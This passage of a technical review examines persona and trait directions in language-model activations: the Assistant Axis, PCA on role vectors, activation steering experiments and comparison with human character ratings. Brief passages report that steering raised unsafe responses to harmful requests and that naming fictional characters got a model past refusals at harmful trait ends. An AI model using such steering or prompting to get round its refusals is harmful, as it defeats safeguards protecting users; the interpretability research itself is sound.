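In *Persona Explorer*, a five-week student project, Demir (2026) applied PCA to sparse-autoencoder features and also found Assistant-like roles at one end of the first component. This is only weak additional evidence, because such features are calculated from activations.

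### Before and after post-training

This contrast could be so large for several reasons. Post-training may have created it by making one persona the default and every other role a departure from it. Pretraining text may already contain it, because people wrote both manuals and ghost stories long before chatbots existed. Or it may be the ordinary contrast between approved and disapproved characters, which also appears as a general factor in people's ratings of one another.

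These explanations can be combined, but they imply different things about base models, which have only been pretrained. If post-training created the contrast, base models should not have it. But the first three role components of Gemma 2 27B are very similar in its base and chat versions (0.93 for the first component), and the default Assistant lies at one end of the first component in both versions.

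The paper's appendix lists these roles at the ends of the first component:

| Column heading | Fantastical end | Professional end |
|---|---|---|
| Base | bohemian, trickster, bard, prophet, romantic | engineer, analyst, researcher, examiner, forecaster |
| Chat | bohemian, hermit, wind, wraith, bard | engineer, reviewer, planner, detective, evaluator |

Lu and colleagues seem to have swapped the "base" and "chat" headings in the appendix. The paper's main table is meant to describe the chat models, but its lists for Gemma match the ones headed "base" in the appendix. Either the appendix headings are swapped or the main table accidentally shows the base model. Neither mistake would change the similarities, which are the same whichever version comes first, but it is unclear which roles belong to which model.

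A bigger problem is that the base model only processed the chat model's responses and did not generate text in any role itself. If the chat model wrote dreamy prose as a bard and bullet points as an analyst, the base model would have needed only to distinguish the two styles. Any competent language model does that, because they continue differently.

The comparison shows that the base model already distinguished these kinds of text along much the same direction, but it doesn't show that the base model's own characters would differ most along that direction, because post-training had already influenced how the chat model played each role. A better test would use characters that the base model wrote itself, perhaps by continuing interviews or diaries. Passages from old novels and manuals would also work, since no chatbot helped write them.

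Lu and colleagues also report that the vectors for each role had a similarity above 0.99 between the two versions. This figure is hard to judge without the similarity between different roles, which they don't appear to report. All role vectors contain what fluent answers to the same 240 questions have in common, so unless they subtracted the average first, the vectors for the ghost and the consultant might be almost as similar.

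*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) uses a stricter comparison on Qwen2.5 models. It first whitens the activations, rescaling them so that a few highly variable directions cannot dominate the result. After whitening, the direction for a misaligned persona had a similarity of 0.31 to 0.32 between the base and chat versions. We can't infer from this how whitening would change Gemma's 0.93, because the direction and the model are both different, but whitening would be a useful check on that figure.

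Steering provides better evidence because the base models generated the text themselves. Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base versions as they completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They generated 400 completions for each opening at each steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant produced more characters who were therapists or consultants and fewer who had a religious purpose. The characters also described themselves more often as friendly, kind and helpful.

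The direction was therefore already associated with human, professional traits in the base models. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful human characters learned in pretraining and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, in post-training. This fits Marks and colleagues' view that post-training refines an existing character. However, steering along a direction cannot show that it was the main axis of variation among the base models' characters. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the Assistant Axes of base and post-trained models looked very similar, but the paper directly compares only role components, and only for Gemma.

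According to the January version of the paper's abstract, the Assistant Axis is the leading component of persona space and is also present in pre-trained models. The abstract for ICML, a machine learning conference, omits both claims. The narrower wording is easier to defend, but researchers shorten abstracts for many reasons, so the change is not necessarily a retreat from those claims.

Research on individual traits also suggests that much of the structure forms early in training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tracked vectors for four traits (evil, humorous, impolite and sycophantic) through the training of two models. In one of them, Apertus, the four vectors were already distinguishable at the earliest checkpoint, after 1.4 per cent of the 15 trillion training tokens, though they continued to change before stabilising. The study did not track the Assistant Axis,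 but the same method could show when it appears.

A structure that exists before post-training did not necessarily come from human writing. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* points out that recent pretraining data may contain text written by aligned models. Gemma 2 appeared in 2024, when the web already contained a lot of chatbot output, so its base version could have learned about the Assistant from other companies' assistants. A base model trained only on text from before 2022 would mostly avoid this problem.

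Other evidence suggests that post-training also contributes to the separation. In *Many Are My Names*, role-played characters kept many of the Assistant's features, while characters in stories had almost none. A feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5 per cent of replies from every role-played character, including a dog. If a chat model plays each role by modifying the Assistant, the roles will differ in how much they modify it, and this difference could become the first component.

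But the comparison with stories is somewhat unfair. The users in this experiment expressed strong emotions, so almost any character could sensibly comfort them, whereas a story has no user to comfort. Danilov and colleagues also discarded features that were about equally active in all settings, which makes the settings look more separate than they are.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) found that after fine-tuning on third-person stories about humans, a model's Assistant took on traits from the characters it resembled. The Assistant may therefore share representations with fictional people, even if they lack the habits it acquired in post-training.

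The evidence favours an explanation in which both pre-training and post-training contribute. The contrast between professional and fantastical writing almost certainly predates post-training. Post-training then made the professional end the default and attached an AI identity to it. It is unclear whether post-training also made this contrast larger than the others, because nobody appears to have compared a base model's own characters with those of its chat version.

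### Angels and demons

The first role component does not separate good characters from bad ones, so approval does not explain it. Bards, romantics, hermits and prophets are at the opposite end from examiners, but the first three are not generally considered wicked, and few people admire examiners more than prophets. Lu and colleagues mention that, in Qwen, the angel and the demon lie at similar distances from the Assistant along the Assistant Axis, whereas a contrast between good and evil should have put them far apart.

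The axis may still partly reflect approval. When Lu and colleagues steered base Gemma towards the Assistant, its characters mentioned fewer traits that the judge classified as neuroticism. The judge's definition included lazy, stubborn and selfish as well as anxious and moody, so the characters may simply have described themselves in more flattering terms.

Approval explains the first trait component much better, at least in Llama, where the component runs from agreeable to antagonistic. It explains Gemma's component less well, because the reactive end includes "whimsical" and "goofy", traits that many people enjoy in a friend but would not want in a tax adviser. Lu and colleagues similarly say that the component seems to separate traits expected of the Assistant from traits that developers would discourage.

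Human ratings could separate general approval of a trait from its suitability for an assistant. One group would rate how much they like each of the 240 traits in a person, and another would rate how well each trait suits a professional assistant. If the second group's ratings better predicted the traits' positions on the component, especially for traits like "whimsical", the component would reflect suitability for an assistant more than general approval.

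### Two vectors for the same role

The way roles were scored may also have made the Assistant contrast larger. A role could produce both a "fully" vector and a "somewhat" vector, and the analysis included both. In the "somewhat" responses the model identified itself as an AI, so the difference between "fully robot" and "somewhat robot" is largely the difference between a character and the Assistant.

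At least 173 of Gemma's 275 roles had two vectors, because there were 448 vectors in total and no role could have more than two. The minimum is 188 roles for Qwen and 102 for Llama.

This can change the order of the components. Suppose the "fully" vectors have a variance of 1 along the Assistant direction and 1.5 along another direction, such as solitary to sociable, so the other direction comes first. If we add a "somewhat" vector for every role, identical to the "fully" vector except that it is 2 units closer to the Assistant, each group's average is 1 unit from the overall average. This adds 1² to the variance along the Assistant direction, raising it to 2. The Assistant direction now comes first, although the roles have not changed.

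The extra vectors are unlikely to be the whole explanation. They add a contrast between two versions of the same role, but the component also separates different roles, such as bards and engineers. Llama had the fewest extra vectors and still produced almost the same component as the other two models. And if Lu and colleagues treated Llama 3.1 70B in the same way, the extra vectors don't guarantee the contrast, because that model didn't show it clearly. Repeating the PCA with only the "fully" vectors would show how much the extra ones matter, but Lu and colleagues don't appear to report this.

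The trait vectors avoid this problem because each trait has one vector and the judge didn't score the answers for AI identity. However, an Assistant contrast can still enter the trait data because the ordinary Assistant is near one end of some trait vectors. It is near the positive end of the vector for "diplomatic", as with the empathy vector discussed earlier, and near the negative end of the vector for "petty".

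Let $A$ be the Assistant's usual activation and $e$ be whatever all departures from the Assistant have in common. If $x$ and $y$ stand for what is peculiar to undiplomatic and petty answers, the two trait vectors are roughly

$$v_{\text{diplomatic}} \approx A - (A + e + x) = -e - x$$

$$v_{\text{petty}} \approx (A + e + y) - A = e + y$$

The shared part $e$ appears in both vectors with opposite signs. Across 240 traits, it would separate traits that the Assistant already shows from traits that it has to act out, and PCA could easily return that separation as the first component. This would also explain why "whimsical" and "goofy" are at the reactive end in Gemma, since a whimsical answer is harmless but still departs from the Assistant's usual manner.

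Lu and colleagues could test this with their existing recordings of the default Assistant. For each trait, they would measure how far the positive and negative answers lie from the Assistant's usual ones, and subtract one distance from the other. If this difference predicted a trait's position on the first component better than people's approval of the trait did, the component would mostly measure departures from the default.

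## Whether moving along an axis changes behaviour

Lu and colleagues steered their models along the Assistant Axis and the first role component, but don't appear to have steered along any of the trait components. Pushing Llama towards the "intuitive" end of its second trait component might make its answers more intuitive, more ornate or no different. Researchers could test this with steering experiments like those already done on single traits, such as extraversion.

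### Directions the model does not use

Suppose a layer produces two numbers that are both high whenever the text is extraverted, but the later layers depend only on the first. The second number would still detect extraversion perfectly, but adding to it would not change the model's answers.

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) seem to have found a direction that tracks a personality trait but does not reliably change behaviour. They calculated a direction for each Big Five trait in Llama 3.3 70B, using activations at the last token of the prompt. Projections onto these directions cleanly separated adjectives for high and low levels of each trait, but adding the extraversion direction to the model's activations did not reliably change its answers.

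The steering calculation itself is simple:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the dose, which can be negative. The researcher has the model answer neutral questions at several doses, and a judge scores the answers for the trait. A careful test also measures fluency, other traits and general abilities, because a change that makes a model more extraverted might also make it ramble.

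### Doses, ceilings and resistance

*PERSONA* steered Qwen2.5-7B, a small chat model, at different strengths with ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five dimension. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100. The table gives the results for seven of the vectors.

| Trait | Dose −1 | No steering | Dose +1 | Dose +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Inventive | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
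| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The scores from the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, seem reliable. Three human experts rated 200 of the answers without knowing the doses, and their average ratings had a mean correlation of 0.91 with the judge's.

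At a dose of −1, the calm vector lowered calmness by 41 points and the dependable vector lowered dependability by 25. Positive doses seemed to have no effect because the model already scored close to the maximum, so testing only positive doses would have missed these effects.

Zeng and colleagues audited 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, using steering doses from 0 to 2.5. The list included general traits and traits describing the behaviour of clinicians, primary school teachers and AI agents. They called a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points at the highest dose. A "steerable" trait started below 70 and gained at least 10. Qwen3-8B had 24 natural traits and 28 steerable ones, while gpt-oss-20b had 29 and 18. All nine traits for AI agents, such as "resourceful" and "goal-oriented", were natural in both models.

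The largest gains in Qwen were for "hyperbolic" and "impolite". Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mostly brings out departures from the behaviour that training has encouraged. That is plausible, but part of the pattern follows from the scale, because a trait that starts at 90 cannot gain more than 10 points. Negative doses would show whether the traits that training has encouraged are hard to move.

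The effect also depends on the layer. In *PERSONA*, adding the careless vector at a strength of +1 gave a score of 84.4 at layer 20, but only 15.6 at layer 15 and 17.5 at layer 25. If moving along a direction at one layer doesn't change behaviour, that is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the direction at all.

A successful steering experiment can still be misleading, because almost any disturbance to a model's activations might make its writing sloppier, and a judge could mistake sloppiness for a careless personality. Steering with random vectors of the same length would test for this, but Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not include such a control.

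### Forced choices and free text

Frising and Balcells built their directions differently. They had Llama answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano and Albus Dumbledore, and briefly explain each answer. They used the answers to score each character on each trait, and the explanations as a description of the character. They then gave Llama these descriptions, asked it ten general questions in character and recorded its activations.

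For each trait and layer, they averaged the activations of characters with the same score and fitted a linear regression:

$$s_i = w \cdot a_i + b + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $s_i$ is a trait score, $a_i$ is the average activation for that score, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error. The weights $w$ give the direction. Unlike a difference between two averages, this method uses the moderately extraverted characters as well as the extreme ones.

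To test the extraversion direction, Llama was given ten statements, five extraverted and five introverted, and asked to pick the five that suited it best. The most reliable direction came from activations averaged over the whole prompt. As the steering strength increased, Llama's choices shifted from the introverted statements to the extraverted ones. Half of the statements came from the questionnaire used to score the characters, so the test was not fully independent of the direction's training data.

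The effect was fragile. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, Llama kept choosing extraverted statements at every steering strength. Frising and Balcells also saw little change in open-ended answers.

*PERSONA*'s vectors, by contrast, had large effects on open-ended answers. The difference may be due to where the researchers added the direction. Frising and Balcells added it at every layer but only at the last token of the prompt, whereas Zeng and colleagues added theirs at every step of generation. Adding it once may be enough to change a forced choice, which comes immediately afterwards, but not a long answer, which continues for many more tokens. Frising and Balcells also read the open-ended answers rather than scoring them, so they could have missed small effects. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence that trait directions cannot change free text.

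They also tried steering along the directions of greatest variance in their data, without success. This result may not apply to Lu and colleagues' principal components, which describe variation among finished trait vectors rather than among activations. The directions that failed were also similar across traits, which suggests that they mostly captured something other than personality.

### Whether traits overlap

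If two trait directions overlap, a push along one also moves the activation along the other. For a second direction $u$ of length 1, the projection changes by

$$\alpha \, v \cdot u$$

This is zero when the directions are perpendicular. Later layers could still mix the two traits, but perpendicular directions avoid the most obvious source of side effects.

Papers seem to disagree about how much the Big Five directions overlap. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) claim in *Activation-Space Personality Steering* that these directions lie in a shared low-dimensional space. *PERSONA* and Frising and Balcells both call theirs approximately orthogonal (perpendicular).

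Bhandari and colleagues calculated the five directions from texts labelled as high or low in each trait, combined the results from several layers and ran PCA on the five vectors. In each of four models, three components explained between 93 and 96 per cent of the variance. These percentages are high partly because five vectors span at most four dimensions after centring. Three components would explain 75 per cent even if the vectors were all perpendicular and equally long.

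Like the trait vectors discussed earlier, these components depend on which pole each trait is named after. Bhandari and colleagues report negative cosine similarities between neuroticism and the other four traits, from −0.41 to −0.55. If the five vectors have equal lengths, centring removes about 21 per cent of their total squared length. Replacing neuroticism with its opposite, emotional stability, would raise this to 51 per cent.

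The cosine similarities are more informative. The largest is 0.682, between extraversion and openness. *PERSONA* calls its vectors approximately orthogonal, even though "calm" and "dependable", which belong to different Big Five dimensions, have the even higher similarity mentioned earlier. The two papers used different models, and *PERSONA* has a separate vector for each pole, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Even so, the papers seem to differ more in how they describe the vectors than in how the vectors are arranged.

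Frising and Balcells found little overlap between the trait directions, but they used regression, which could have made the traits look more independent than they are. A trait score from ten five-point answers can take at most 41 values, so for each question they fitted thousands of weights to at most 41 average activations. Many directions fit so few points equally well, so the chosen direction is partly arbitrary, and arbitrary directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular. The directions were not just noise, though, because those for the same trait agreed reasonably well across token positions.

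#### Whether steering one trait moved the others

*PERSONA* tested one pair of vectors together, holding the dose of the outgoing vector at +1 and varying the dose of the compassionate vector from −1 to +2. At layer 20, agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1.

The paper treats the change in extraversion as negligible and calls the vectors causally independent. The change is small and within the margins of error, but extraversion rose with the dose at all five layers tested, so there may be a slight real effect. More importantly, the result covers only one pair of vectors. Calm and dependable, which overlap much more, would have been a harder test.

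Adding and subtracting the vectors also had sensible effects. The researchers turned a 44-item Big Five questionnaire into short scenarios and scored the model's responses. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high but lowered agreeableness.

Bhandari and colleagues steered each trait separately and could raise or lower it in nearly every case. In Llama 3 8B, the average gap between high and low steering was 2.64 points on a scale from 1 to 5. They don't report how steering one trait affected the other four, though one of their sample answers suggests this was worth measuring. Steered towards low conscientiousness, Llama planned to copy an essay from the internet, but it also complained "I hate writing essays!" and predicted "I'll probably fail!" A psychologist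 might read this as anxious as well as careless. One answer is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the negative similarity between conscientiousness and neuroticism.

Forcing all five directions to be perpendicular made steering much weaker, so only the pairs with a similarity above 0.5 were separated. The weaker steering suggests that the part the traits share contributes to the effect, and that removing it also removes some of each trait.

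Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with every pair of 19 general traits, giving each vector a dose of 2.5. In 107 of the 171 pairs (63 per cent), at least one trait lost more than 20 points compared with steering for that trait alone. Both traits lost that much in 40 of these pairs, and only one did in the other 67.

All 40 failures involved two steerable traits. Pairs that included a natural trait never failed, presumably because the model tends to show that trait anyway. Some failures are unsurprising, as it is hard to write an answer that is both angry and optimistic. The dose could also be a cause, since 2.5 was the highest that Zeng and colleagues used for a single trait, and applying two traits at that dose may be too much.

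Steering can also have side effects beyond personality. In *PERSONA*'s test with harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe responses 25.3 per cent of the time without steering. This rose to 29.8 per cent with the inventive vector and fell to 20.5 per cent with its opposite, the consistent vector. So the vectors can be combined at moderate steering strengths, at least for some pairs, but they are not fully independent.

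### Strength and coherence

Bhandari and colleagues looked for the highest steering strength that kept average fluency at 3.5 or more out of 5. The fluency prompt in their appendix contains instructions for rating the personality trait instead of fluency. This is probably a misprint. When they steered Llama towards low neuroticism, its answers scored 1.0 for neuroticism and 5.0 for fluency, and a judge rating the same trait twice would be unlikely to give such different scores.

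They also checked general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. Llama 3 8B scored 69.3 per cent without steering and between 67.1 and 69.7 per cent with it. However, MMLU is a poor way to detect damage from steering. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from six personas, including "evil", "humorous" and "loser". For every persona except hallucination, MMLU scores changed by no more than half a per cent, even at steering strengths that made the models' ordinary answers incoherent.

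Coherence fell in both directions, but earlier and faster when Izawa and colleagues pushed the models towards a persona. They suspect the residual stream is the wrong place to intervene because it carries the output of every earlier layer. A vector calculated from it may therefore also contain information unrelated to the persona, which steering would amplify too.

#### Steering selected attention heads

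They tried steering closer to where the persona arises. In each layer of a transformer, a part called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. It consists of separate units called heads, each of which adds its own contribution to the residual stream. To find the heads that matter for a persona, Izawa and colleagues calculated a score for each head:

$$s_i = p_i \cdot p$$

Here $p$ is the persona vector measured at the output of the whole attention layer, and $p_i$ is head $i$'s contribution to it. The same three heads in layer 20 of Qwen scored highly for all six personas. Llama had three such heads in layer 14.

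They then tested whether the models use these heads when following an ordinary persona instruction. They told Qwen to adopt each persona while they set the output of the high-scoring heads to zero, starting with those in layer 20. The persona scores fell sharply, while coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable. Removing randomly chosen heads caused no such fall. Removing a component gives better evidence that a model uses it than steering alone, because it tests whether the model needs the component rather than how the model responds to an artificial push.

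To compare places to steer, Izawa and colleagues measured how much of a trait each method could produce while keeping coherence at 80 or more out of 100:

$$\frac{1}{c_{\max} - 80}\int_{80}^{c_{\max}} t(c)\,dc$$

Here $t(c)$ is the highest trait score that a method reaches with coherence of at least $c$, and $c_{\max}$ is the highest coherence that all methods reach. Suppose $c_{\max}$ is 95, and a method reaches a trait score of 60 for coherence up to 90 but only 30 above that. Its result is (10 × 60 + 5 × 30)/15, or 50.

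Steering the three heads to make Qwen humorous scored 60.7, compared with 17.8 for steering the residual stream at the end of the layer. Steering towards and away from each of the six personas made 12 cases per model, and steering the heads worked best in 11 of them for Qwen and 9 for Llama. Steering the residual stream just after attention worked better in the other three Llama cases, which were attempts to induce evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

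The coherence score is slightly biased against the hallucinating persona, because the judge's definition of coherence excludes hallucinations. A model that hallucinates as intended should therefore lose points even if its prose is perfectly clear.

The method may also localise traits less precisely in larger models. Izawa and colleagues found the relevant heads spread over several layers in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. A principal component could be even harder to localise, because it combines many traits. Scoring the heads on their contribution to the component, instead of to a single persona vector, would test this.

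### How to test "analytical to intuitive"

In a good test of Llama's second trait component, the researchers would first set aside 40 of the 240 traits at random and run PCA on the other 200. They would then check that the new second component, $w$, still points in nearly the same direction as the original.

The geometry gives a prediction for every trait that they set aside. If $w$ has a length of 1, adding $\alpha w$ to an activation moves it along trait vector $v_i$ by

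$$\alpha \cos(v_i, w)$$

The test is whether, as the dose increases, measured scores rise for traits with a large positive cosine, fall for those with a large negative cosine, and stay about the same for those with a cosine near zero.

The researchers would have Llama answer 50 new questions that mention none of the traits, adding the vector at every generated token, and would repeat the experiment at a few layers. Doses of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 would be a sensible start, where 1 is the length of a typical trait vector. Negative doses are essential because the default Assistant may already be near the analytical end.

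A judge model from a different family would score each answer for one trait at a time, given only the question, the answer and the trait's definition. Human raters would check a sample. The researchers would hide the dose and the component's name from both, since a rater who knows that an answer is supposed to be "intuitive" is more likely to rate it that way. The judge would also rate coherence, and the researchers would exclude any dose at which the answers became incoherent.

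Researchers would also count figures of speech and measure the length of each answer. If moving in the positive direction along the component produced more metaphors but left the quality of the reasoning unchanged, "plain to ornate" would be a better name for it. If the answers only got longer, neither that name nor the current one would be right.

The controls would be 99 random directions perpendicular to $w$, each with the same length as the push along $w$. They should be random mixtures of the trait vectors, because a direction drawn from the whole activation space would have little relation to any of the traits and would be too weak a comparison. With four nonzero doses and 50 questions, the controls require 19,800 answers, far fewer than Lu and colleagues generated for each model's roles.

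For every direction, the researchers would calculate how strongly the changes in the trait scores correlate with the pattern predicted for $w$. If $k$ of the 99 random directions matched that pattern at least as well as $w$ did, the probability of such a good match by chance would be roughly

$$p = \frac{k + 1}{100}$$

Each random direction also has its own predicted pattern. If the model followed those patterns as closely as it follows the component's, almost any mixture of traits would change behaviour as predicted, not just the component. "Analytical to intuitive" would then be a convenient summary of how the trait vectors vary, with no special role in how Llama produces its answers.

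## Comparison with human impressions of character

Psychologists studied how people form impressions of one another long before language models existed, so their findings offer an outside standard for a model's axes. In 1946 Solomon Asch published experiments in which students formed an impression of a person from a list of adjectives, such as "intelligent" and "industrious". Some lists also contained "warm" and others "cold", and that one word changed how students understood the rest. According to *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, 2007), an intelligent person seemed wise if warm and sly if cold.

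In 1968 Seymour Rosenberg and two colleagues looked for the dimensions behind people's impressions of character. They gave undergraduates 64 trait words and asked them to group the words that tend to describe the same person. The more often students grouped two words together, the closer the researchers counted them. They then used multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of distances into a map, to place the words on a flat surface so that the map matched these distances as closely as possible.

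Rotating a map of this kind does not change the distances between words, so the distances alone do not determine its axes. Rosenberg's team therefore asked new participants to rate the same words, and checked how well the ratings lined up with directions on the map. Kervyn, Fiske and Yzerbyt (2013), in *Integrating the stereotype content model (warmth and competence)*, recount that the team first tried general ratings such as good–bad and hard–soft. Ratings on two qualities that another psychologist had proposed, social good–bad and intellectual good–bad, fitted better. The good end of the social axis has words such as "sociable", "popular" and "sincere", and the good end of the intellectual axis has "intelligent", "skilful" and "determined". The two axes are nearly at right angles, with general goodness running diagonally between them.

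Psychologists now usually call these dimensions warmth and competence. According to Fiske and colleagues, warmth concerns whether another person means well, and competence concerns whether that person can act on those intentions. They argue that people judge warmth first and give it more weight.

The evidence that there are only two dimensions is weaker than the evidence for the dimensions themselves. Connor and colleagues (2024), in *Unconstrained Descriptions of Facebook Profile Pictures*, point out that Rosenberg's team chose 39 of the 64 words to allow comparison with Asch's results. Connor and colleagues had 2,188 Americans describe 1,000 profile pictures in their own words, and found 13 interpretable factors among the 500 most common descriptions. Warmth split into sociability and morality, and competence into ability and assertiveness. The other factors included age, adventurousness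 and stylishness.

### 77 million ratings

Geng and colleagues compared a language model with a much larger set of human impressions, collected through an online quiz run by the Open Source Psychometrics Project. Visitors choose fictional worlds they know and rate characters from them, for example by moving a slider between "cowardly" and "brave" for Hermione Granger. The published data contain 77 million ratings from 3.4 million anonymous raters.

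Geng and colleagues started with the quiz's 499 scales and removed those about characteristics such as age, appearance and occupation. They kept a remaining scale only if at least ten characters had an average rating of 30 or below and at least ten had 70 or above, since a scale on which everyone scores near the middle does little to distinguish the characters. This left 414 scales and 2,000 characters. A typical average combines 26 people's ratings of one character on one scale.

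The researchers then calculated the correlation between each pair of scales across the characters. If people rate mostly the same characters as brave and loyal, those two scales have a high correlation. The results form a square table with one row and one column for each scale.

The table describes fictional characters, so it reflects the conventions of fiction as well as people's beliefs about personality. If screenwriters often make geniuses rude, genius and rudeness will correlate in the table even if they don't in life. A model trained on plots, reviews and fan discussions could learn the same conventions.

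### The model's side of the comparison

The model was Qwen 2.5 7B. For each scale, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten everyday situations in which people at opposite ends would act differently. The instructions ruled out situations that mentioned the trait or made one course of action look better.

Qwen then played a named character with the relevant trait and described what it would do. One system prompt begins "You are Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being *cunning*". For each end of a scale, Geng and colleagues used the five characters with the most extreme human ratings. Qwen gave three replies as each character in each of ten situations, for a total of 150 replies per end.

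GPT-4.1-mini scored the replies, and Geng and colleagues averaged the activations only for replies that scored clearly at the intended end of the trait. In a small check of these replies, human annotators agreed with the intended end for 79 per cent, found 15 per cent ambiguous and placed 6 per cent at the opposite end. Subtracting one end's average activation at layer 20 from the other's gave 385 usable trait vectors. Geng and colleagues then correlated every pair of vectors to make a second table with the same rows and columns as the human one.

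The character names helped to overcome the refusals described earlier. When the prompts named only the trait, Qwen produced enough usable replies for 255 of 402 scales. Of the 54 morally loaded scales, 18 had too few usable replies at the harmful end. Adding the character names raised the total to 385 scales, and all 54 morally loaded scales then had enough usable replies at the harmful end.

### The Mantel correlation

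The Mantel correlation measures how well two such tables agree. One lists the correlation for each pair of traits in the human table, lists the model's figures for the same pairs, and correlates the two lists:

$$r_{\text{Mantel}} = \operatorname{corr}\left(\{H_{ij}\}_{i<j},\ \{M_{ij}\}_{i<j}\right)$$

Here $H_{ij}$ is the human correlation between traits $i$ and $j$, and $M_{ij}$ is the model's. The condition $i<j$ means that each pair counts once. Three traits have only three pairs, as in this invented example:

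| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and kind | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Warm and clever | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Kind and clever | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.97. The model's figures are lower on average, but this doesn't affect the correlation, which depends only on whether the columns rise and fall together. A model that related all its traits too weakly could still score close to 1.

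To test whether the agreement could be due to chance, we shuffle the trait names in one table and recalculate the correlation. For example, if we swap "kind" and "clever" in the model's table, its figure for warm and kind becomes 0.0, the one for warm and clever becomes 0.6, and the one for kind and clever stays at 0.3. The correlation drops to −0.97.

Three names have six possible orders, and the true order gives the highest correlation. That would happen by chance one time in six, so three traits are far too few for a test. With 385 traits there are 73,920 pairs and too many orders to try them all, so Geng and colleagues drew 10,000 at random. Each trait appears in 384 pairs, which means the figures aren't independent, so they shuffled whole traits rather than individual figures.

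### How closely the tables agree

The Mantel correlation between the human table and Qwen's was 0.765. The shuffled tables gave correlations centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.0037, and none came close to 0.765, so chance cannot explain the match. But a model would pass this test easily if it had learned only that warm people are usually kind and clever people are usually knowledgeable.

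Some of the agreement could come from near-synonyms. Geng and colleagues linked any two scales with a human correlation of 0.8 or more, positive or negative, and dropped every pair of scales connected by one or more of these links. Without those pairs, the Mantel correlation fell to 0.708.

This control is stricter than it sounds. It removed 15,297 pairs from a set of 385 traits, which is possible only if at least one linked group contained 81 or more traits. A group that large can't consist only of synonyms, so the control must also have removed many pairs with quite different meanings. The agreement that remains does not depend on the model matching "friendly" with "warm". Whether it could still come from the meanings of the words is a question for the later discussion of constructs.

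A preference for one end of each scale might explain more. Joyful, kind, forgiving and diligent are all good things to be, so knowing only which end people prefer would be enough to predict the direction of many correlations. Geng and colleagues don't appear to have tested this. They removed the first principal component from every trait vector, which lowered the Mantel correlation to 0.614, but that component concerns competence rather than goodness in general. A direct test would be to have people rate how much they like each end, build a third table from those ratings alone, and measure how much better Qwen's table matches the human one than the third table does.

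#### What the character names contribute

Geng and colleagues used the human ratings to choose the characters for their main experiment. Their claim that they built the trait vectors without any information about how similar the traits are is therefore not quite true of that experiment. People tend to rate the same characters as both cruel and cold, so the prompts for "cruel" include cold characters, and the vectors for the two traits may resemble each other for that reason alone.

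The 385 scales also shared characters. Each scale needed ten, but there were only 877 different characters in all, so each character served for more than four scales on average. Two scales with a high human correlation were especially likely to share characters.

Geng and colleagues also made vectors from prompts that named the trait but no character. On the 220 traits for which every method worked, the Mantel correlation was 0.635 with the trait alone, 0.707 with the character alone and 0.775 with both. Part of the increase may come from better role-play, since a named character gives the model more information than an adjective alone. The rest may come from the human ratings used to choose the characters. These two explanations are hard to separate with these figures, so I would treat 0.635, which is still a substantial correlation, as the safer estimate of what Qwen contributes by itself.

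#### Where people and model disagree

Agreement varies a lot between traits. Geng and colleagues correlated each trait's row in the human table with its row in Qwen's. The median correlation was 0.80, and the highest was 0.92, for the scale from empath to psychopath. Scales such as Coke–Pepsi (0.10), insider–outsider (0.01) and activist–nonpartisan (−0.14) had the lowest correlations.

They attribute the disagreements to traits on which people's ratings carry little reliable information. This is convincing for Coke–Pepsi, since it is hard to say how a Pepsi sort of person would behave differently from a Coke sort of person. It is less convincing for leisurely–hurried, which describes visible behaviour but showed an agreement of only 0.15. Every scale had also passed the filter that required characters near both ends. Comparing each trait's agreement with how consistently people rate it would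 test this explanation.

#### Other models

All of these results come from one small model. Geng and colleagues expect other language models to have the same structure because they think it is present in how people write about each other. That is a reasonable prediction, but they haven't tested it.

The nearest evidence from other models is their self-descriptions. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) asked 22 models to rate their own typical behaviour on 464 scales from the same quiz. Ratings from commercial models such as Claude and GPT followed the human pattern of which traits go together, and the fictional characters most like these models included Data, the android from *Star Trek*. Ratings from the open models, including Qwen 2.5 7B, were noisier as a group and sometimes contradictory.

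A model can have well-organised trait vectors and still rate itself erratically. Prama and colleagues took one answer per scale, with some randomness in the model's word choice, while Geng and colleagues averaged many replies. A self-rating also describes only the model's own character, so it gives little evidence of how the model relates courage to kindness in anyone else.

### Competence first, warmth second

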